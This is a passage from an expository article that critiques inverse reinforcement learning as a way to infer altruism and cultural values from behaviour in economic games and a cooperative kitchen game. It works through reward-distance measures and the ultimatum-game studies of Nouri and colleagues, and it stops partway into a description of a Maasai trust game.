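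Researchers can't rule out confusion by showing that choices aren't random, because a mistaken rule can produce very regular choices. People who misunderstand a game also often don't know it. In the survey by Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 72% gave a wrong answer to the payoff question and only 3% said they didn't know. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that contributions were not spread evenly over the possible amounts, and that only 2.8% of players said they hadn't fully understood the task, but neither result rules out confusion.

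### Players who seem to change their minds

Studies that sort public goods players into types usually label some of them "confused" or "other". Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many of these players switch between two intentions, one cooperative and one selfish. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people from published experiments lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

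They first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, together with the average contributions of their groupmates. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time when comparing two sequences, so a sudden drop in round 3 can match a similar drop in round 8. They settled on six clusters for the 10-round games, including steady free riders, steady cooperators, and players who start generously and then abruptly stop.

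They then applied inverse Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After each action, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The inverse method searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Hausladen and colleagues divided a player's own contribution (the action) and the others' average contribution (the state) into five levels each, so a reward function is a table of 25 numbers.

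The researchers' version gives each player two such tables, one for each intention, and a probability of switching intentions after every round. The intentions are hidden, so the model estimates how likely each one is at each moment. The researchers named the intentions afterwards by checking which one's estimated probability most often peaked when contributions did.

A cluster counts as "Switchers" if its estimated intention meets three conditions: the correlation from one round to the next is below 0.15, the switching probability is above 0.35, and the frequency of crossing the halfway point between the two intentions is above 0.25.

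| Rounds in the game | Players | Switchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,110 | 456 | 41% |
| 10 | 362 | 123 | 34% |
| 20 | 498 | 49 | 10% |
| 30 | 968 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 2,938 | 628 | 21.4% |

Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people start out uncertain, try both approaches, and settle on one if the game is long enough. They therefore advise that forgiving a partner's lapse may be better than ending the relationship if the lapse is likely to reverse by itself.

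### A coin would also switch half the time

The Switchers change intention with a probability of 39% to 48% per round. Someone who tossed a coin each round to decide between paying everything and paying nothing would switch 50% of the time, show no correlation between rounds and often cross the halfway point. This player would meet all three conditions without having any intentions about cooperation.

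At exactly 50%, the two accounts become impossible to tell apart. If a player is equally likely to have either intention next round, whatever the present one is, the probability of an action in a given state is

$$P(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{\text{coop}}(a \mid s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{\text{selfish}}(a \mid s).$$

This is a single random policy, and one reward function with noisy choices can produce it. Switching between intentions is detectable only when intentions persist from one round to the next. If the two intentions are equally common and the switching probability is $q$, the correlation between intentions in consecutive rounds is $1-2q$, which is 0.22 when $q$ is 39% and 0.04 when $q$ is 48%.

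Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching rate of roughly 50% in the 10-round games as a sign of "neither noise nor gradual learning", but the rate alone can't show this. In their appendix, they call the same cluster "highly stochastic" and say its members alternate unpredictably between extremes. The model's average log-likelihood for these players is −0.72. If that figure is per choice, it is close to the −0.69 that a fair coin would give.

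Another of their arguments against noise is that the Switchers form a cluster of their own and are not just leftovers. The clustering as a whole was stable when they repeated it on random subsets of players. But the Switchers' average silhouette score, which measures how much closer players are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, was 0.00, so this cluster has no clear boundary. Players who chose at random could also form a stable cluster, because their sequences would look more like one another's than like those of steady free riders or cooperators.

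Another argument is that a model with two intentions predicted new data better than a model with one. But this comparison pooled all the players. Some of them steadily cooperate and others steadily free-ride, so a second reward function would improve the predictions even if nobody switched intentions. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, also rose by 75.2 when Hausladen and colleagues added the second intention. They chose two because this was the smallest rise from adding an intention, but the usual rule of choosing the model with the lowest value would favour one.

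The best evidence for their reading is that these players alternate between all and nothing, whereas somebody picking amounts at random would often choose something in the middle. This suggests that the player sees two distinct options and may be trying them out. But a confused player trying to find out which option pays more would do the same, so the pattern doesn't show that the player's concern for others is changing.

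The decline with game length is hard to interpret too. All the 7-round data come from one study with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, and the 20-round games include a way to punish others, so the games differ in more than length. Short games also make one of the conditions for being a Switcher easier to meet. In a sequence of $T$ independent choices, the measured correlation between neighbouring rounds averages about $-1/T$, which is −0.14 for 7 rounds and −0.03 for 30. By a standard approximation, a player with a true correlation of 0.3 would have a measured correlation of around 0 over 7 rounds and 0.23 over 30, and so would look like a Switcher only in the short game.

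As a check, the researchers could run simulated players who choose by coin toss through the same analysis and count how many it labels as Switchers. They could also analyse only the first seven rounds of the 30-round games. If people begin by switching and later settle down, many Switchers should appear there. The advice to forgive a single lapse may be sound either way, since a random lapse is as likely to reverse as a deliberate one.

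### Returning a favour

Helping can also rise and fall because a person follows a fixed rule about how to treat others. Suppose a cook gives the neighbour's reward a weight of 0.8 if the neighbour helped last time and zero if not. With a precision of 2, and with passing costing 1 point and bringing the neighbour 1 point, the cook passes 40% of onions in the first case and 12% in the second. An observer who fits a single altruism weight and ignores the neighbour's behaviour gets a different answer for each neighbour:

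| How often the neighbour helps | How often the cook passes | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 34% | 0.68 |

The same cook seems three times as altruistic with the most helpful neighbour as with the least helpful one. The rise in sharing after the helpful round of the kitchen game may have a similar explanation. The observer can reduce the problem by including the neighbour's last action in the state. A fixed reward function can then assign a higher value to helping someone who has just helped.

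That doesn't account for a cook who helps in order to receive help. If passing an onion loses the cook 1 point now but brings back help worth 1.5 points later, a purely self-interested cook gains 0.5 points by passing. An observer who thinks the neighbour would have helped anyway needs a $\lambda$ of 1.5 to explain the same choice. The observer therefore also needs to know what the cook expects the neighbour to do in return.

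*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports on 2,118 people who played repeatedly with a program. Compared with a program that chose at random, their odds of cooperating were about 4 times as high with one that copied their previous move and about 2.6 times as high with one that always cooperated. Cooperating leads to future cooperation only with the copying program, so the larger increase may be partly self-interested investment, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure. A model with a fixed reward and no information about the partner would infer greater altruism from both increases.

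Some of the players studied by Hausladen and colleagues contributed generously at first and stopped near the end, which the researchers compare to feeding a cow before milking it. These players may have wanted money throughout and contributed only to keep the others contributing. A model that allows intentions to change can still represent them as cooperative people who turned selfish.

Players in a single-round game have no prospect of repayment, so the strategy method can measure how strongly they match others without that motive. *The determinants of trust* uses the slope of a player's contribution against the others' contributions as a proxy for reciprocity. But the Lausanne players also matched computers, which could neither do them a favour nor receive one. Researchers who use this slope to measure reciprocity should therefore first measure it when people play with computers.

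## Comparing rewards learned from different groups

Reward functions fitted to the behaviour of two groups of players would differ even if both groups understood the game equally well and had no favours to return. The difference may be partly arbitrary, such as where zero is set in each function, and partly due to chance in the training or in who signed up. To attribute the rest to what the groups want, a researcher needs a measure of difference that excludes changes with no effect on behaviour. The researcher also needs to know how much two functions learned from the same group would differ.

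### Where a ratio puts its zero

The kitchen study's Sharing Ratio is the average learned reward along sharing traces divided by the average along cooking traces. If these averages are 2 and 4, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 4 to every reward raises the averages to 6 and 8 and the ratio to 0.75. But it gives the player no reason to play differently, because a round always lasts 60 seconds and the player collects the extra 4 per step whatever they do.

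Oliveira and colleagues use min-max normalisation, which rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1, to remove the effect of adding a constant. If rewards run from 0 to 10, averages of 2 and 4 become 0.2 and 0.4. Adding 4 to every reward changes the range to 4 to 14 and the averages to 6 and 8, which also rescale to 0.2 and 0.4. The ratio of the rescaled averages is 0.5 both times, provided that the same range applies to every trace.

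However, the lowest reward now sets the zero. If the function gives −10 instead of 0 to one square that players rarely enter, the averages become 0.6 and 0.7 and the ratio rises to 0.86. Two groups could therefore have different ratios because of a square that has nothing to do with sharing. The published formula doesn't specify which rewards set the range, so how much this matters in the kitchen study is hard to know.

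### A bonus that later steps take back

Rescaling also does not remove potential-based shaping. Suppose a player needs four steps to carry an onion from the onion store to either the counter or the pot, and there is no discounting. If the shaping potential rises evenly from 0 at the store to 1.6 at the counter, but stays at 0 on the way to the pot, each step towards the counter earns an extra reward of 0.4, the change in potential.

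| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, original reward | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Potential after the step | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | |
| Sharing, shaped reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cooking, either reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Sharing Ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1. All these rewards still lie between 0 and 1, so if the lowest and highest rewards are elsewhere in the kitchen and don't change, rescaling has no effect.

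The two functions produce the same behaviour only if play continues after the player drops the onion. The player then loses the 1.6 by walking from the counter back to the store for another onion. If the round ended at the drop, the player would keep the 1.6, and at a choice precision of 1 the odds of sharing would be about five times as high.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the general condition. Shaping does not affect a comparison of total rewards over recorded episodes if every episode has the same first state and the same last state. The onion traces do not meet this condition because they all begin at the store but end in two different places. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, face a similar problem because their model adds up rewards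 only a few steps ahead. Shaping would leave the potential of the last state in that sum, so they exclude shaping from the model.

The kitchen study's network assigns rewards to states rather than steps, so it can't represent every kind of shaping. But its inputs include the player's position and direction. A player who has just stepped towards the counter is usually facing it, so the network could approximate the shaped rewards in the table.

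One remedy is to extend each trace until the player is back at the onion store, so that any shaping adds up to zero. The researcher should then compare total rewards, because an agent maximises its total reward, not its average per step. A three-step sharing trace that averages 0.8 per step totals 2.4, and a five-step cooking trace that averages 0.6 totals 3. The Sharing Ratio is 1.33, but an agent comparing these totals would prefer to cook.

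### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between reward functions, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that removes shaping before it compares anything. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a step out of state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

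$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

If shaping gives the counter a potential of 1.6, every step out of the counter loses 1.6. The average $m$ for the counter also falls by 1.6, so subtracting it cancels the loss. Steps into the counter gain $1.6\gamma$, which the term $\gamma\,m(s')$ cancels. The last term removes constants.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 if the functions differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive multiplier. It is 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Ignoring multipliers helps when comparing groups, because a group whose choices are twice as noisy gets a fitted reward half the size.

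Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that use the environment's actual transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as random moves, and the average runs over the states that can follow. It then divides each function by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. Averaging over the next state removes S′-redistribution too, so the kind cook and the malicious cook, who pass equally often to a neighbour who uses half the onions, are at distance zero.

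Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when the functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising one function instead of the other. EPIC lacks the second guarantee. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

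STARC is also the better choice for the kitchen. EPIC draws the next state at random, so it includes jumps the player cannot make, and for a reward function defined on states its adjustment only subtracts a constant. It would therefore fail to remove shaping that the network had expressed through the direction the player faces. STARC should remove this shaping because it uses only possible steps.

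### What a small distance can hide

Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward can be badly wrong even when the policy trained alongside it imitates very well. In their maze task, a simulated object must get around a wall to reach a goal. Two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward function together, produced policies that scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as the −5.2 scored by policies trained on the true reward. But the learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, and new policies trained on them from scratch scored −27 and −31. Reward functions learned from two groups could likewise reproduce each group's play well, yet differ from each other mainly because of errors in what was learned.

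The distance between two rewards also depends on which steps are used to compute it. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except for a larger reward at a spot far from the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when computed on steps from an expert, who never goes near that spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random steps. The onion traces are similarly limited, because they cover only the trips between picking up an onion and putting it down.

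*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC has trouble even without a trap. When agents on a grid could move only to neighbouring squares, their data covered less than 10% of the steps that EPIC's formula considers. EPIC was then little better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards at recognising two shaped versions of the same function. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), part of the problem is that EPIC evaluates a learned function in situations outside its training data. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance that relies more on observed steps. Its upper limit on the error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's.

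STARC distances can be hard to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was 0.90, on a scale where opposite functions are 2 apart. The estimates still put the tested functions in the right order, so they are more useful for ranking functions than for measuring exact distances.

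*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1 and notes that almost any two reward functions are roughly unrelated. It puts the distance between unrelated functions at about 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 0.71. A distance well below that of unrelated functions shows little more than that two groups of cooks were both trying to make soup, because the part of the reward that concerns the neighbour may be a small share of the total.

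These distances measure how much two reward functions differ, but not in what way. A distance of 0.1 between two groups doesn't show which one cares more about the neighbour, or even whether the difference concerns the neighbour rather than, say, the route to the stove. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when researchers have the true reward to compare against, which they never do with people. Skalse and colleagues also leave settings with several agents to future work. A researcher could still use the distance to check whether two functions differ, and then examine behaviour in situations where only concern for the neighbour should matter.

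### How far apart are two fits to the same group?

Training a neural network involves chance, so the same data can produce different rewards. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to people playing a road-crossing game and a driving game. They trained it three times and chose one of its settings partly by how consistently the runs estimated how far ahead players plan. Learned rewards need a similar check. Suppose two training runs on the Latino players' traces gave adjusted rewards with a correlation of 0.8. Their EPIC distance would be about 0.32, so a distance of 0.3 between the rewards learned for Latino and White players would be no larger than the distance between two fits to the Latino players alone.

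*Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example from ordinary reinforcement learning of how results can vary between training runs with the same objective. Three runs with one objective produced effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and three runs with another produced 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each effect was statistically significant when compared with its own run's controls. But comparing only the second runs would suggest that the second objective has a much larger effect, while comparing only the third runs would suggest the opposite. Oliveira and colleagues describe training one reward function on each set of traces, so their results don't measure this variation.

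Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. In a hypothetical example consistent with the overall total, Latino players share 20% of onions and White players 14%. The learned rewards for sharing then differ by 0.43 in the two-option version of the kitchen. If all 2,958 traces were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.10, making it highly significant. But each player contributed about ten traces. If choices by the same player have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.21, and the difference is barely significant at the usual 5% level.

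*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in an estimated policy affect the learned reward. Under the softmax rule, rewards depend on the logarithms of probabilities, so errors are largest for rare actions, which often include altruistic ones. With 100 observed choices, the standard error of the logarithm is about 0.23 for an action that people take 16% of the time and about 1 for an action they take 1% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical methods for quantities calculated from learned rewards, after a normalisation has selected one of the equivalent reward functions. To compare two groups, researchers would have to apply the same normalisation to both.

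A shuffling test would account for both kinds of chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the 300 players to groups of 110 and 190, trains a reward function on each group, and records the distance between the two functions. After many repetitions, the distance between the real groups' functions counts as evidence only if it is larger than nearly all the shuffled distances. Nyanhongo and colleagues use a related idea to identify agents by their learned rewards. Their method works only if rewards learned from the same agent are closer together than rewards learned from different agents.

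A reward function fitted to a whole group may not describe any of its members, even if the estimate is precise. Suppose half the players share 2% of their onions and the other half share 30%. A fit to the pooled traces puts the reward for sharing 1.66 below the reward for cooking, as it would if everyone shared 16%. Separate fits put it 3.89 below for the first half and 0.85 below for the second, which average 2.37. Fitting a reward to each player, with some pooling to steady the estimates, would show whether two groups differ in their typical members or in the number of very generous ones.

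### Offers in four countries

In 2012, well before the kitchen study, Nouri, Georgila and Traum compared rewards learned from different cultures. Their paper, *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide \$100 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing.

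People usually offer much more. In experiments that Roth and others published in 1991, offers were highest in the United States and the former Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. Nouri and colleagues consider three explanations. People in one country may be better at getting what they want, which seems unlikely in such a simple game. People in different countries may have the same goals but face partners who behave differently, just as drivers in Japan keep left because everyone else does. Or they may have different goals.

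Proposers with the same values could make different offers in two countries because the responders differ. Suppose a proposer is dividing \$100. Responders in one country accept a \$30 offer 60% of the time, those in another accept it 90% of the time, and everyone accepts \$50. A selfish proposer expects \$42 from offering \$30 in the first country and \$63 in the second, so this proposer will offer \$50 in the first and \$30 in the second.

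To represent goals, Nouri and colleagues score each choice by a weighted sum of several values:

$$\text{Value}(\text{choice}) = \sum_j W_j\, V_j(\text{choice})$$

The values include the player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between them, and the smaller of the two gains. A person who puts most weight on the smaller gain will favour an even split.

In *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014) first set the weights by hand, using published scores for national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. For example, they gave the four values weights of 2, 2, 1 and 4 for a collectivist player dealing with a member of the same group. Their American characters offered an average of \$41.88, close to the \$42.25 that Americans offered, but their Israeli characters offered \$21.66, while Israelis offered \$41.71. Their Japanese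 characters refused 1% of offers, while Japanese people refused 19.3%. The researchers acknowledge that choosing weights this way involves fairly arbitrary decisions.

### Learning the weights

For the IRL version, Nouri and colleagues built simulated proposers and responders for each country from the distributions of offers and refusals that Roth and others reported. That study gave figures for the first and last rounds, so they interpolated the rounds in between to make a five-round game. The simulated players from each country then played one another to produce the demonstrations. The learned weights therefore describe an average pattern for each country, not any individual's sequence of choices.

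The researchers used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which starts with a random policy, runs it against the simulated partner, and compares the results with the demonstrations. It then adjusts the reward weights to reduce the difference, trains a new policy on the new reward, and repeats until the policy's results are close enough to the demonstrations. The researchers ran the algorithm many times for each country and role, obtaining many sets of weights.

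The learned reward is much more flexible than a sum of four values. It pairs conditions such as "own gain is at least 10" and "both gains are equal" with each possible action. The 33 listed conditions and 11 possible offers give a proposer 363 weights, and further weights depend on the players' accumulated winnings. One condition, that the player's own gain is at least 0, is always true, so pairing it with an offer of \$50 lets the function reward that offer whatever happens next. Such a function can represent a habit as easily as a goal, which makes it harder to use as evidence against the explanation based on convention.

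Nouri and colleagues measured fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions, so lower figures mean a closer match to human data. IRL fit better than both random weights and a reward for money alone in every country and role. For Japanese proposers, the typical figures were 0.74 for IRL, 4.01 for random weights and 4.86 for money alone. The result suggests that people want more than money, but the comparison favours IRL, which had hundreds of adjustable weights and was tested on the same data used to fit them.

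They then compared each learned policy with the human data from all four countries. Nouri and colleagues report that, in most cases, the policy trained on a country's data was the best model of that country. Their figures support this in only three of eight cases: Japanese proposers, Yugoslav proposers and American responders. For American proposers, the American policy was the worst match of the four, with a divergence of 2.84, and the Japanese policy was the best, with 1.05. The American responder policy was the best match for responders in every country.

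### Swapping the weights

The most informative test swaps the reward functions between countries. For each country, Nouri and colleagues kept the simulated partners the same and trained four policies against them, one with each country's weights. They then checked which policy best matched the behaviour of people in that country. They had learned many sets of weights for each country, and used ones whose results were near the median. The last column of this table shows the median result for random weights from the earlier test.

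| People to match | US weights | Japanese weights | Israeli weights | Yugoslav weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposers | 2.84 | 7.32 | 14.13 | 11.78 | 3.95 |
| Japanese proposers | 7.71 | 1.58 | 4.89 | 14.25 | 4.01 |
| Israeli proposers | 3.92 | 5.93 | 1.27 | 19.52 | 3.68 |
| Yugoslav proposers | 3.32 | 7.90 | 19.84 | 1.73 | 9.28 |
| US responders | 0.08 | 6.77 | 0.08 | 19.10 | 0.61 |
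| Japanese responders | 14.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 15.25 | 0.64 |
| Israeli responders | 7.62 | 6.95 | 0.10 | 13.08 | 0.58 |
| Yugoslav responders | 7.51 | 8.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Cross-prediction is a stronger test than comparing the weights themselves. Two sets of weights can look very different and still produce the same choices, because one is a shaped or rescaled version of the other or because several conditions overlap. Cross-prediction compares only behaviour, so differences that don't affect behaviour with those partners can't affect the result. It also addresses the explanation based on convention. If people everywhere had the same goals, one country's weights should reproduce another country's behaviour once the policy has adapted to the partners there.

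A country's own weights fit best in six of the eight rows and tied for best in the other two. Nouri and colleagues conclude that cultures differ in their goals and not only in their circumstances. Both ties involve the Israeli responder weights, which fit all four countries with divergences between 0.08 and 0.12, so one set of goals is enough to explain responders' behaviour in every country. The American and Japanese weights fit Israeli responders badly, which the researchers say needs further investigation.

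The size of the failures is a reason for doubt. Weights from another country did worse than random weights in 19 of 24 cases. People in Pittsburgh and Tokyo may have different values, but American values should still predict Japanese behaviour better than arbitrary numbers do. The American responder policy, used unchanged, had a divergence of 0.13 from Japanese responders. A new policy trained on American weights against Japanese proposers had a divergence of 14.94. The two tests did not always use the same sets of weights, but the gap is very large for a choice between accepting and refusing.

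A likely explanation is that the learned weights are reliable only in situations that occurred during training. Some weights depend on a player's exact total winnings, such as \$150, and those totals vary with the partner. The weights for totals that rarely occurred in the American games could have almost any value without affecting the fit, but they matter once a policy trained in the Japanese games reaches those totals. Nouri and colleagues themselves suggest that the algorithm may not always have converged, or that the model may need more features.

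If one country's weights reproduce another's behaviour, a difference in goals isn't needed to explain the data. If they fail, the countries may have different goals, or the weights may not transfer even between groups with the same goals. To help separate these possibilities, the researchers could learn weights from people in one American city and test them with partners from another. If those weights also did worse than random ones, the failures between countries would be poor evidence of cultural differences.

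The kitchen study could use a similar test, with some Latino and White players kept out of the training. Each group's reward function would predict these players' choices, and repeated training runs would show how much the predictions vary. All players in Round 1 faced the same program, so differences between their actual partners can't explain the results, although players may have brought different expectations.

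Nouri and Traum (2013), in *Prediction of Game Behavior Based on Culture Factors*, attribute differences between cultures to different distributions of weights across individuals. The country averages used for IRL can't show these distributions. Nouri and Traum also acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the learned weights represented the players' actual values. In a follow-up with players from the United States and India, they asked people about their values directly.

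## When a learned reward counts as a social value

There is a good case that a learned reward function could sometimes describe a person's values, which would give researchers less need to ask about them. Someone who values other people's welfare gives it weight in many situations, including new ones. A reward function that predicted a person's choices across many new situations would describe that consistent weight, whatever mental process produced the choices.

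A program that copies a cook has to learn separate probabilities for every state in the kitchen, and none of them applies to any other game. A copied sharing rate of 16%, for example, doesn't predict how often the cook would help elsewhere. An altruism weight is a single number that can be used to predict behaviour in other games. If a cook's weight is 1/3, the cook should help about half the time in any game where the other person gains three times what the cook gives up, and more often when the gain is larger. That prediction could easily fail, so success in several unrelated games would be strong evidence that the weight describes something about the cook.

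A reward function is also easier to inspect than a copied policy. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that administrators could check the learned values periodically while a system continues to learn from a community. Nouri and colleagues see a further advantage over the scoring sheets that negotiation researchers use, which can't reveal a motive the researchers left out. They go too far in saying that IRL avoids this problem because it makes no assumptions. They chose the features of their reward function by hand, and no amount of data would reveal a motive that those features can't represent.

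### Four explanations of one gap

Suppose one group shares 20% of its onions and another shares 14%. Each of the four explanations in the table produces exactly these rates. In the first three, players have a choice precision of 2, a player who passes an onion loses 1 point, and the neighbour gains 1 point if they use it.

| Explanation | Group sharing 20% | Group sharing 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals | Altruism weight of 0.31 | Altruism weight of 0.09 |
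| Different expectations | Expects the neighbour to use 61% of passed onions | Expects the neighbour to use 18% |
| Different understanding | 74% know what the counter is for | 52% know |
| Different make-up | 48% men | 22% men |

In the second and third rows, every player has the same weight, 0.5. In the third row, players who don't know what the counter is for never pass an onion. In the last row, men share 32% of their onions and women 9%, regardless of group. In all four cases, an observer who ignores expectations, understanding and gender would attribute the whole gap to the reward.

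The last row uses the proportions of men in the kitchen study. Men would have to share more than three times as often as women for the groups' make-up to explain the whole difference, which is unlikely. Expectations are harder to dismiss, because in Round 1 the players had never seen the neighbour do anything with an onion and had to rely on their experience outside the game. People from a community where neighbours usually accept help might pass more onions for that reason alone. This would be a real cultural difference, but a program that represented it as greater concern for others would keep giving to people who had no use for the gift.

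### Equal offers, different answers

In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Playing Simple Economic Games Online*, Nouri and Traum (2013) recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about half in the United States and half in India. Each person divided 100 points with another player. Some played the ultimatum game, and the rest played the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse the offer. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents for every 10 points, so giving away 40 points cost them 20 cents.

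After making an offer but before learning the result, each person rated how much they cared about eight goals, from −5 (strongly against) to 5. The goals included getting a lot of points, the other player getting a lot of points, and both having the same number.

Americans offered 43.02 points on average and Indians 43.85, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings differed significantly on three goals: getting a lot of points, getting more than the other player, and having a chance of a lot of points at the risk of getting none. Nouri and Traum conclude that people in the two countries use different valuation functions. If so, an observer who saw only the average offers would have missed the difference. One person might offer 43 points because they like equality, and another because a lower offer would feel embarrassing.

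The ratings are weaker evidence of what caused the offers, because people gave them after choosing and may have been justifying what they had just done. Some participants also played against a virtual human, an animated character that talked to them, instead of someone they believed to be a person from their own country. This changed the ratings of six of the eight goals, but made no significant difference to offers except in the ultimatum game among Indians. The character also asked the rating questions, while the other participants filled in a written form, so some people may have been answering politely.

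Offers also varied with the type of game, averaging 39.6 points in the dictator game and 47.6 in the ultimatum game. This gap is nearly ten times as large as the one between countries. Ratings of six goals differed between the games too, including how much people cared about the other player's points. Each person played only one game, so these differences are between people. But a stable value shouldn't depend on which game someone happened to get, so the ratings seem to reflect the situation as well as the person.

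Even sincere ratings don't show how people trade one goal against another. Someone who gives 5 to their own points and 5 to equality could offer 50 points or 30. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, although a general habit of giving high ratings would probably have affected all eight goals. Nouri and Traum planned to build virtual players from the reported values and compare their play with that of people from each culture. That would be a better test than the questionnaire alone, especially if the virtual players were used to predict behaviour in a game the participants had not yet played.

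### What choices leave out

The economist Amartya Sen argued for decades that choices alone don't reveal motives. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) he used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two people might cooperate because they follow a social rule, although each would still prefer to defect. If cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the other 2, an observer who assumes they choose without error would infer an altruism weight of at least 1/2 for both, even though their actual concern for each other could be zero.

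Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two reasons for departing from self-interest. People act from sympathy when another person's welfare affects their own, so that helping makes them better off too. They act from commitment when they help because they think they should, even if another choice would leave them better off. Sen gives the example of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he should have been happy to see his friend with the large one. His annoyance suggests that he was following a rule of politeness and expected his friend to follow it too.

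In the onion game, the same altruism weight can fit a cook who acts from sympathy and one who acts from commitment. When the neighbour calls for help, the sympathetic cook passes an onion because the neighbour needs one, and the committed cook passes one because people should answer such a call. A researcher could tell them apart by having the neighbour sometimes call when it has plenty of onions and sometimes stay silent when it has none.

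Sen also concluded that a single ranking of outcomes is too simple to describe someone who acts from commitment. He proposed adding rankings of rankings. For example, a cook may put points first but wish they put the neighbour first. A reward function fitted to the cook's behaviour describes the ranking they act on, but not the one they would rather have.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple but would have taken one if there had been two. Under the softmax rule, the odds of taking a particular apple over taking nothing depend only on the difference in reward between those options, so a second apple shouldn't matter. An observer might therefore conclude that the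 guest chooses erratically. Adding "last apple" to the state would account for the guest's choices, but the observer needs to know something about table manners to think of it.

Defenders of revealed preference can accept most of this, because they can treat choices as basic and make no claim about motives. To them, an altruism weight is shorthand for a pattern of choices, and predicting well is enough to justify it. This is reasonable for many uses of IRL. For example, a self-driving car has to predict whether another driver will make room, and the driver's reasons don't matter if the prediction is right.

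The defence is less convincing in games, where even the shorthand needs an assumption about what each player expects the others to do. Motives also matter when a researcher wants to predict behaviour in a new setting. The sympathetic cook and the committed cook behave alike until the neighbour calls for help it doesn't need. A researcher who treats the weight only as shorthand can't also present it as a measure of how much a group cares.

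### A gift game among the Maasai

Players also have to decide what kind of situation a game represents. In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) ran 50 trust games with Maasai men in north central Kenya. Both players started with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give any amount of his money to the second, and Cronk tripled the gift. The second player could then return any part of what he had.

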